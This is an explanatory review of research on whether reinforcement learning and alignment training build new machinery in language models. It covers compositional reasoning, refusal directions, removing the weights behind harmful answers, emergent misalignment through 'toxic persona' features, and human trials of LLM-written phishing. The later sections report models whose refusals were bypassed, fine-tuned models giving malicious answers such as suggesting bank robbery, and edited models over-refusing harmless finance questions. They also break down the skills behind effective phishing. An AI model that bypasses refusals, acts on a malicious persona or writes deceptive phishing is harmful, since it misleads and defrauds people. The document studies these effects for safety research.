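Ablation did far more damage in a model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, where switching off about ten emergent heads often brought scores close to zero. But a collapse like this doesn't show that the heads are specific to reasoning, because switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions in the smaller distilled model also brought every mathematics and science score to zero.

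### Could the base model already give the answer?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached the question without looking inside the models. They asked whether a base model could already produce the right answers that it gives more often after reinforcement learning. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

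chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256).

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

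Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Training raises this to 80% on three quarters of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The average single-attempt score rises from 1% to 60%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 75%. In one real training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell.

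Two further results fit the view that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's written solutions, though this check used only two problems. A distilled model, by contrast, solved substantially more problems than its base model however many attempts both had. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something their vectors could not reproduce.

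One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time. It would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Guessing probably helps base models more, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, and a model that repeats one wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts.

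Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six clear cases. The sample is small, but one valid solution is enough to show that the model could reach the answer by reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses may exaggerate the base models' lead, but they don't account for all of it.

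A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts does not do the task reliably, but repeated attempts can make up for this if success is easy to recognise. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but no program can tell which of 256 emails will fool its reader. On long tasks, even a good check may not help unless it applies to each step. If a task has five steps and each works 1% of the time, an unchecked run succeeds once in ten billion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce an emergent capability without building new circuits, just by making the model's existing successes more frequent, which is all that Yue and colleagues say it does.

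### Learning to combine two functions

Base models have seen so much mathematics that it is hard to be certain a problem is new to them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task using 25 functions that edit strings of letters and have meaningless names such as "func_16". If one function removes vowels and another reverses a string, applying the first and then the second turns "bank" into "bnk" and then "knb".

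Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, each prompt gave the definition of one function, and the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to recall what each function did from its name. In the second stage, the prompts gave only function names, and the model received a reward only for a correct final string. The researchers kept some functions out of this stage for testing. The model had learned these individually in the first stage but had never practised combining them.

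| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never been trained on more than two.

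Weak individual skills can't explain the results in the first row. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If it had applied the functions in turn, with independent errors, it would have got about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples right. The model lacked the ability to combine the functions.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the model's errors on three-function problems. Before the training, the model ignored one of the functions in more than half of its answers and misread the order in most of the others. Afterwards it never ignored a function, and its most common error was getting an individual function wrong. The training even helped on a different task, Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Accuracy with three numbers rose from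 about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but only in a model that had first learned the basic Countdown skills.

Yuan and colleagues argue that their results refute the view that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up when it had more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues may therefore have gotten their result because base models already had a reasonable chance of solving the benchmark problems.

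The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning amplifies the habit of carrying one function's output into the next, rather than specific answers. The starting model sometimes did this already, since it could solve many pairs given enough attempts. Once it did so reliably, it could solve longer chains that it had almost never completed before. The first stage may even have suppressed the habit, since it used about 116,000 examples with one function each and could have taught the model to stop after one. In that case, the second stage would partly have restored an ability the original Llama model had.

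It is less clear why rejection fine-tuning did so badly when it learned from the same problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests an answer from a smaller experiment, in which a transformer rewrote strings of symbols and every step could be checked. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on attempts that reach the right answer, even through invalid steps, and never trains it to avoid failed attempts.

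### When reinforcement learning does not teach composition

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning extended composition only if the model had already seen some examples of it. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did arithmetic in a system of 11 numbers with shuffled labels. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could reason forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

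The researchers fine-tuned the model on problems with two to five operations, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the model on problems with six to nine operations.

| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on 2–5 operations | After reinforcement learning on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
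| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned which one to use for which problem, and this change in what triggers each method accounted for most of the improvement. The model also became more accurate at each method, but only when it practised on harder problems. Models that had seen only one method never discovered the other.

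In a separate experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues linked several short problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model on problems with three to five parts, but only if the fine-tuning data had included two-part problems. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that wrote small programs. Supervised fine-tuning on a handful of examples that the models could not solve by a shortcut was enough to teach them composition. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions.

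Different practice problems may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two-part problems, which their model could already solve sometimes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had three to five parts. Their model was also much smaller, which may have mattered.

A theory by Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, shows why the starting point could be decisive. They treat a model as a collection of fixed skills, one of which it selects at each step. For each skill at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

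*ρ* = probability of a correct final answer if the model selects the skill ÷ probability if it selects something else

Training makes the skill more likely if *ρ* is above 1 and less likely if *ρ* is below 1. In their simplest example, the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. Writing "1, 1" always earns the reward, and writing "2, 2" earns it half the time. All other answers fail. If the model initially writes 1 with probability *p* at each step, then starting with 1 succeeds with probability *p* and starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2, so

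*ρ* = 2*p* / (1 − *p*)

This is above 1 only if *p* is above 1/3. A model that starts at 50% learns the perfect answer, but one that starts at 20% learns to write "2, 2" and stays at half the possible reward, even though it already had the right skill.

We can apply the same ratio to the arithmetic of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Suppose that any wrong step leaves the model with a random one of the 11 numbers, so that it is still right 1/11 of the time. If the model would do all the remaining steps correctly with probability *q*, a correct step now leads to the right answer with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/11. Dividing by 1/11 gives

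*ρ* = 1 + 10*q*

The correct step is six times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward if *q* is 0.5, but only 1.1 times as likely if *q* is 0.01, as it might be in a model that has never linked two problems. At that ratio, random successes make the correct step hard to pick out. Two-part examples would raise *q* before reinforcement learning begins. In the string task, by contrast, a wrong step almost never leads to the right string by chance, so even rare successes would be informative. This explanation fits both results, but neither team tested it.

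Barzilai and colleagues also show that the number of training iterations needed depends on the structure of the task. If each correct step improves the chance of success even when other steps are wrong, the number of iterations grows with the square of the number of steps. If partial success is worth almost nothing, it can grow exponentially. Their theory assumes that the skills never change, so we can't use it to determine whether training builds new ones.

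It also matters whether the practice problems combine skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Training on sequences of operations generally helped with both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences. The difference was greatest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. Models did almost perfectly on the individual operations, but the accuracy of those trained only on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the merging problems grew.

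They explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

chance of failing the sequence ≤ coverage factor × error rate on single operations

For a sequence of *T* operations, the coverage factor is at least *T*, and it grows if the sequence leads to situations that were rare in single-operation practice. With a 1% error rate and 30 operations, the bound is at least 30%. If the model meets situations ten times as often in the sequence as in practice, the bound can exceed 100% and guarantees nothing. If some situations never occurred in practice, as can happen when branches merge, even a perfect record on single operations doesn't guarantee success on the sequence.

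These results suggest that reinforcement learning should extend composition when it uses composite problems that the model can sometimes solve, and when wrong methods rarely earn the reward. It should fail when it uses only isolated skills, or starts with composites that the model can solve only by chance. *OMEGA* (2025) fits the first kind of failure. Its models, trained on two separate mathematical skills, often scored above 69% on them but in almost all cases could not solve problems that needed both. In a more successful case, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on joined pairs of mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

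How a task combines skills also affects when a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models learning Countdown mastered calculations that split into two balanced halves before long, lopsided ones. Counting the skills in a task is therefore not enough to predict when a model will learn it.

### Composition in text and composition in circuits

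Most of these experiments measured only what the models wrote. When Yuan and colleagues' Llama model applies three functions, it can write down each intermediate string and read it back, so it may need no new link between the functions inside the network. Its new skill could be chaining functions through text, with a changed trigger making it continue after the first one. The researchers call this a genuinely new skill, and the behaviour is new, but it is also what we would expect from recombination.

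Composition can happen mostly in the software around a model. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model to write code that divides a long document into short pieces and sends each piece to a separate language model call. Training covered only how the coordinating model divided the work. The system then handled tasks 2 to 64 times as long as those in training, because each call still received a short piece of a familiar kind.

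Attention outputs in Mistral-7B give some evidence of whether the model recognises that a task has two parts. Liu and colleagues compared these outputs for queries that needed one skill and queries that needed two. On a composite task that the model did badly, the two groups were as similar to each other as the queries within each group. On a composite task that it did well, the two groups were clearly less similar. When the model fails to combine skills, the problem thus seems to begin with not distinguishing the composite task from the simple ones. Making the same comparison before and after reinforcement learning could show whether training fixes this, but Yuan and colleagues did not do so.

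Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine steps internally instead of writing each one out. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a transformer to rewrite symbols one step at a time. Reinforcement learning first made these steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into one, for example by going straight from A to C without writing B. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a workshop version of the study, reports that the trained model solved problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even with far more attempts. Whether such strategies emerged also depended on how pretraining had organised the individual steps.

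When a model merges the steps from A to B and from B to C, it no longer writes B, so it cannot be chaining those steps through text. It might compute B internally and pass it on, which would take a new connection and perhaps a copied part in a later layer. Or it might have learned to map A directly to C, which would be a new part. The written steps look the same in both cases, so one cannot tell, even from a complete record of them, which circuit the training produced.

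## Whether harmful output has machinery of its own

The experiments so far used sums, names and strings of letters, which developers do not train models to treat specially. But alignment training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and this training could leave a model with parts that it uses only for harmful text.

### Knowledge, skill and readiness

To write a phishing email that works, a model needs knowledge, such as how a particular bank words its messages, and the skill to use it to get a reader to act. The model must also comply with the request, but compliance is not part of the capability. Many tests of dangerous behaviour measure all three together, because an answer counts as harmful only if the model complied, had enough knowledge and applied it well.

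*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of its answers. A model can know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them, or it can refuse most requests and give dangerous answers to the rest. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to cause harm.

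### Refusal as a gate

If refusal only blocks harmful output, the model still has the knowledge and skill for a harmful task, and removing refusal adds no new capability. Arditi and colleagues found strong support for this view in 2024, when they stopped open chat models from refusing by removing a single direction from their activations.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three open chat models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model refused. When the researchers asked the models whether certain harmless requests could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction to their activations tended to change the answer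 from no to yes, but adding the refusal direction left it at no. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely affected their internal judgement of harm.

The refusal mechanism itself may be new. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through training. It compared directions inside the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and later training rotated them only once, to a similarity of 0.757 with their earlier form. The refusal direction had a similarity of 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. Most of the refusal direction therefore seems to have formed in later training.

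Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, reached a different conclusion after studying three other base models, which already refused 16% to 48% of the harmful requests in one dataset. In each model they found a refusal circuit containing less than 1% of the parameters, and ablating it stopped refusals on that dataset. But their search chose neurons by optimising for refusals, so it may have assembled a circuit from neurons that don't normally work together. Separate searches of the same model found circuits with an average overlap of 0.26.

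The two results are compatible if base models have a weak tendency to refuse and later training mostly builds a stronger mechanism beside it. The kind of training also matters, since *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that different training methods changed how three models computed refusals. But even if the refusal mechanism is entirely new, it holds harmful output back, so it can't explain where the ability to produce that output came from.

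### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful answers depend on individual weights (parameters) that harmless tasks don't need. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

They first collected 412 harmful requests, together with answers that the model itself gave with refusal bypassed. They then scored every weight by its effect on the probability of those answers:

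loss = −log(probability of the answer, given the request)

score = weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of the weight's score. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01. The harmful answer becomes slightly less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it. Weights with strongly negative scores were the candidates for removal.

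The researchers also scored the weights on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected those with the largest scores. In the Llama model, the candidates were the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, and the protected set was the top 0.07% for harmless ones. They then set every unprotected candidate to zero.

This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The researchers scored how harmful the output was from 0 to 1, based on specific, relevant detail as well as willingness to answer. In one set of tests with refusal bypassed, all three models' scores fell by more than 99%. In another set, with different requests, the two Qwen models' scores fell by 93% and 95%, but the Llama model's fell by only 44%. Models that could neither refuse nor answer often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

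The removal caused a small loss in general performance. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in the Llama model and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the largest drop was in following instructions. The damage was greater on harmless topics close to harmful ones. The Llama model's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of these questions, but it began 73% of its answers with an apology.

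The effect also transferred between kinds of harm. Removing the weights that Orgad and colleagues found with malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost all other pairs showed similar transfer. For each pair, they found the weights without using any requests that involved both kinds of harm. Some sharing is unsurprising, since ordinary tasks share many components too, but the weights for different harms overlapped substantially with one another and hardly at all with the weights for trivia. Since malware and hate speech require very different knowledge and skills, the shared weights probably do something more general than either task.

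Two controls showed that the choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. Removing the next-ranked candidates reduced harmful output, but less than removing the top-ranked ones.

The removed weights were necessary for most of the harmful output but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only these weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed. The full mechanism must therefore include the general machinery for producing language.

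Much of the knowledge also survived. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, although less well than before. The Llama model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and the quality of the smaller Qwen model's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful output, which would be surprising if the removal had erased what the model knew. However, some of the restored answers looked harmful but contained nothing useful.

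### The separation grows during alignment training

The same method could not isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for trivia, harmful output declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. So the method doesn't find a separate set of weights for every ability. But trivia questions cover so many subjects that they make a rather easy contrast. A narrower harmless task, such as writing sales letters, would have been a better test of whether harmful output is unusually separable. The researchers note that other capabilities may be separable too.

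Base models showed far less separation than aligned ones. When the researchers allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points, they reduced harmful output by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by only 48% in its base model. The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions of about 93%, but they already refused many harmful requests, probably because their pretraining data included examples of refusals.

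OLMo-3-7B shows how the separation developed. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. Ten points is a large loss for the final model, which scored only 45% to begin with.

| Last completed training stage | Model could still refuse | With refusal bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | Not tested |
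| Training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights reduced harmful output, but much of the reduction came from the model refusing more often. Once the model had gone through preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, removing the weights greatly reduced harmful output even with refusal bypassed.

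This sequence can't show which part of the training caused the change, because each stage also added general training. A comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, suggests that learning to follow instructions is not enough to cause it. With refusal bypassed, that model's harmful output fell by only 12% for a 5-point loss of accuracy, compared with 82% for the aligned Llama model. Separation also varied with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers found none at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with a significant loss of accuracy at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

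### New machinery or a changed trigger?

Alignment training might create new circuits specifically for harmful output, or it might concentrate control over general skills in a few weights. In the second case, a model would write harmful text with the same circuits it uses for harmless text, and only what triggers those circuits would have changed.

The order of events suggests a change in what triggers harmful output. In the tests where models could still refuse, the Llama base model scored 0.66 for harmful output and the aligned model scored 0.58. OLMo scored 0.70 after its main pretraining and 0.45 at the end of training. The models could already produce harmful answers before the separable weights appeared, so those weights can't be the source of the ability.

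The side effects support the same conclusion. A model that becomes cautious with harmless questions about money seems to have lost some control over when to answer, since it is unlikely to lose its knowledge of finance along with its ability to produce hate speech. Orgad and colleagues also report that some of the removed weights normally inhibit refusal. Their title refers to a "distinct mechanism", but they describe alignment training as concentrating an existing dependence into fewer weights, which is closer to changing what triggers existing machinery than to adding new machinery.

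*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found strong overlap between the main directions in which useful and harmful fine-tuning changed a model's weights. This also counts against separate machinery, but it doesn't contradict the removal experiments, because a few individual weights can be critical even if both kinds of fine-tuning change the network in broadly similar ways.

Refusal behaves like a single switch, but harmful output is spread across more layers. Removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as removing them from the whole model. For harmful output, the researchers had to remove weights from 16 of the 32 layers in the Llama model to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough.

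The small number of weights doesn't establish whether harmful output has its own machinery either. At the 2 bits per parameter that Johnston and colleagues assumed, 80,000 weights could store about 20 kilobytes, or a few pages of text, which is far too little for everything a model knows about malware and poisons. But removing a few critical weights can disable a much larger circuit, and alignment training might have copied some general writing machinery into a circuit used mainly for harmful text. The incoherent answers would fit such a copy, but they would also fit a changed trigger, because a model that can neither refuse nor comply may have no trained response left. On balance, the changed trigger is the better explanation, mainly because the harmful output came before alignment training.

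### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one subject can also make a model misbehave on very different ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this "emergent misalignment" in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals because the misbehaviour appears across a much wider range of prompts. "Emergent" here refers to this spread, not to an emergent capability.

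In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the cause of emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, it suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. They re-expressed the model's activations as 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. They then added or subtracted each of the 1,000 most promising features to see which affected behaviour. The one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is active mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misbehaviour.

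Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such personas during pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies them, because a malicious character would plausibly give bad advice. If so, fine-tuning changes what triggers the existing personas. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so a loss of refusal can't explain it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four open models. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. The documents that most activated the important features were often about villains and domination, yet fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning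 on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did, so the form of the training text matters as well as its subject.

None of this directly shows that the machinery existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested that by looking for persona directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and took the directions from the difference in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the harmful training's effects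 altogether, not only their spread beyond that behaviour. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been aligned, so the directions may have formed after pretraining.

Orgad and colleagues identified weights associated with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, removed them, and then fine-tuned the model on the bad advice. The model learned the narrow behaviour about as well as it did without the removal, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Removing weights identified in one domain often had the same effect when the model was trained on another. Removing the weights associated with answering harmful requests reduced misalignment only occasionally, which is further evidence that willingness to comply with harmful requests and broad misalignment have different causes.

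Separately fine-tuned models also share components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and ranked the attention heads in each by how much they contributed to the change. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. In a test with only nine prompts, replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the version trained on financial advice, and from 39% to 23% in the one trained on medical advice.

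The evidence is less settled than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Misaligned models had seemed to recover quickly with a little good data, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length. Some internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently appear with it.

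### What this implies about dangerous skill

The experiments on emergent misalignment measured how malicious the answers were, so they provide evidence about a model's readiness to cause harm but little about its skill. A model that suggests robbing a bank, for example, has not become better at robbing banks. The removal experiments come closer to measuring skill, because their scale gives higher scores to specific and relevant detail, but a detailed answer can still contain code that doesn't run or an email that fools nobody.

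These results suggest that models don't store dangerous skills separately from ordinary ones. If they did, the separation should have been clear in base models, which could already produce harmful answers. Instead, it mostly appeared when training taught the models to treat harmful requests differently. This makes it more likely that a model writes a scam with the circuits it uses for other persuasive text.

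Circuits that harmful and harmless tasks share may still be new, however. For example, a new feature that tracks the reader's doubts would improve sales letters and job applications as well as phishing emails, so training might create it without any harmful examples. The method of Orgad and colleagues would probably miss this feature, because it finds what is special to harmful answers and protects weights that matter for harmless tasks.

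The removal experiments also only cover models up to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is from 2024. The separation grew with model size in the Qwen family, but we don't know whether it continues to grow in frontier models.

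## How the writing of effective phishing text could be explained

Whether a phishing email works depends on the people who read it as well as on the model that wrote it. A sum is right or wrong whoever checks it, but no email is effective until somebody acts on it. We can define the effect of a model's emails as the difference between two measured rates:

effect = share of readers who act on the model's emails − share who act on comparison emails

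In most trials, acting means clicking a link, which is only the first step towards losing a password or money.

This definition makes the capability partly a fact about readers, so it can seem to jump when the model has barely changed. Suppose that each reader has a threshold and acts on any email more convincing than that. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, then

share who act = Φ((quality of the email − average threshold) / spread of the thresholds)

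where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The table uses an invented scale of quality on which the average threshold is 60.

| Quality of the email | Readers much alike (spread 5) | Readers very different (spread 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 31% |
| 55 | 16% | 40% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 65 | 84% | 60% |
| 70 | 98% | 69% |

An improvement from 55 to 65 raises the response from 16% to 84% in the first group, but only from 40% to 60% in the second. The change inside the model is the same in both cases. It could be as modest as a more accurate feature for a bank's tone, which is a stronger part and needs no new circuit. (Quality may itself rise steeply if it depends on several skills that multiply.)

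A score that gives partial credit would reveal the gradual progress, as it does when it replaces exact-match scoring, but the jump in the number of victims would still be real. Recipients' responses can also change while the model stays the same, for example after a company trains its staff to spot scams.

### Trials on people

The best-known human trials are small, and they don't separate the model's contribution from other factors. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) recruited 112 people at a university and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received an existing phishing email, and the second received one written by GPT-4. The third received an email that people had written using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible, relevant and consistent with what its reader expects. The fourth received an email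 produced using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

In 2024, Heiding and other colleagues ran a second trial, with 101 people. This time, software searched the web for facts about each person, and a language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) used them to write a personalized email.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked in 2023 | Clicked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody involved in the trial (existing phishing email) | 19–28% | 12% |
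| Language model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| People alone | 69–79% | 54% |
| Language model and people together | 43–81% | 56% |

The 2023 result is weak evidence about GPT-4. Each group had about 28 people, so GPT-4's lead over the existing email amounts to a few extra clicks. Everyone in a group received the same email, so the trial compared four emails rather than four methods in general. The researchers had told participants to expect targeted marketing, which probably made them less suspicious. All four emails used the name of a coffee chain that had just opened a branch near the campus, so the same model might have had a different click rate a year earlier.

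By 2024, automated phishing emails did as well as emails written by human experts. This doesn't show that the newer models had acquired a persuasive ability that GPT-4 lacked, because too much else had changed. For 88% of the participants, the software found accurate and useful information, which it passed to the model in the prompt. GPT-4 might have done much better in 2023 with the same help.

Later results don't show a steady upward trend either. In 2025, Heiding and journalists at Reuters sent emails written by several chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked, compared with 54% in 2024. The readers and the emails were both different from those of 2024, so the drop doesn't mean the models had become worse.

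Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 56 papers on phishing text written by language models. Most are about generating or detecting such text, and only two have users' susceptibility as their stated focus. They also quote industry figures of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These figures exactly match those from the 2024 trial, so they may well be the same result repeated, and we shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

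The review by Chen and colleagues is more informative about where the effectiveness might come from. It sorts the methods of generating phishing text into nine groups by what the attacker controls. Only one group involves control over the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it. The others work through the request, the conversation, the output or the software around the model. In one group, which includes a USENIX Security 2026 study of personalised spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), the attacker supplies a profile of the target or has software retrieve one. In some other methods, the model does several subtasks that are each harmless but together yield a phishing message. This chaining through text can make emails more effective without any change to the network.

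### Six skills and what researchers have found inside models

Writing an effective phishing email seems to take at least six general skills, all of which have harmless uses. The evidence that models have identifiable mechanisms for these skills varies from skill to skill. Much of it comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a speaker's age, from a model's activations. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

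| Skill | Harmless use | What researchers have found | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent business prose | Reports and letters | A circuit for planning rhymes, but none for a whole letter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Imitating a sender's style | Ghostwriting | Directions that change the style of the output | Alpaca 7B |
| Modelling the reader's beliefs | Teaching | A circuit for the beliefs of characters in short stories, and directions for a user's traits | Llama 3 70B, Llama 2 13B |
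| Persuasion | Fundraising | Directions that track whether persuasion is working | A small Llama model |
| Using personal details | Customer service | Circuits that find the right name or object in a prompt | GPT-2, Llama 7B |
| Readiness to deceive | Writing a villain's dialogue | Directions and features for deception | Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Mythos Preview |

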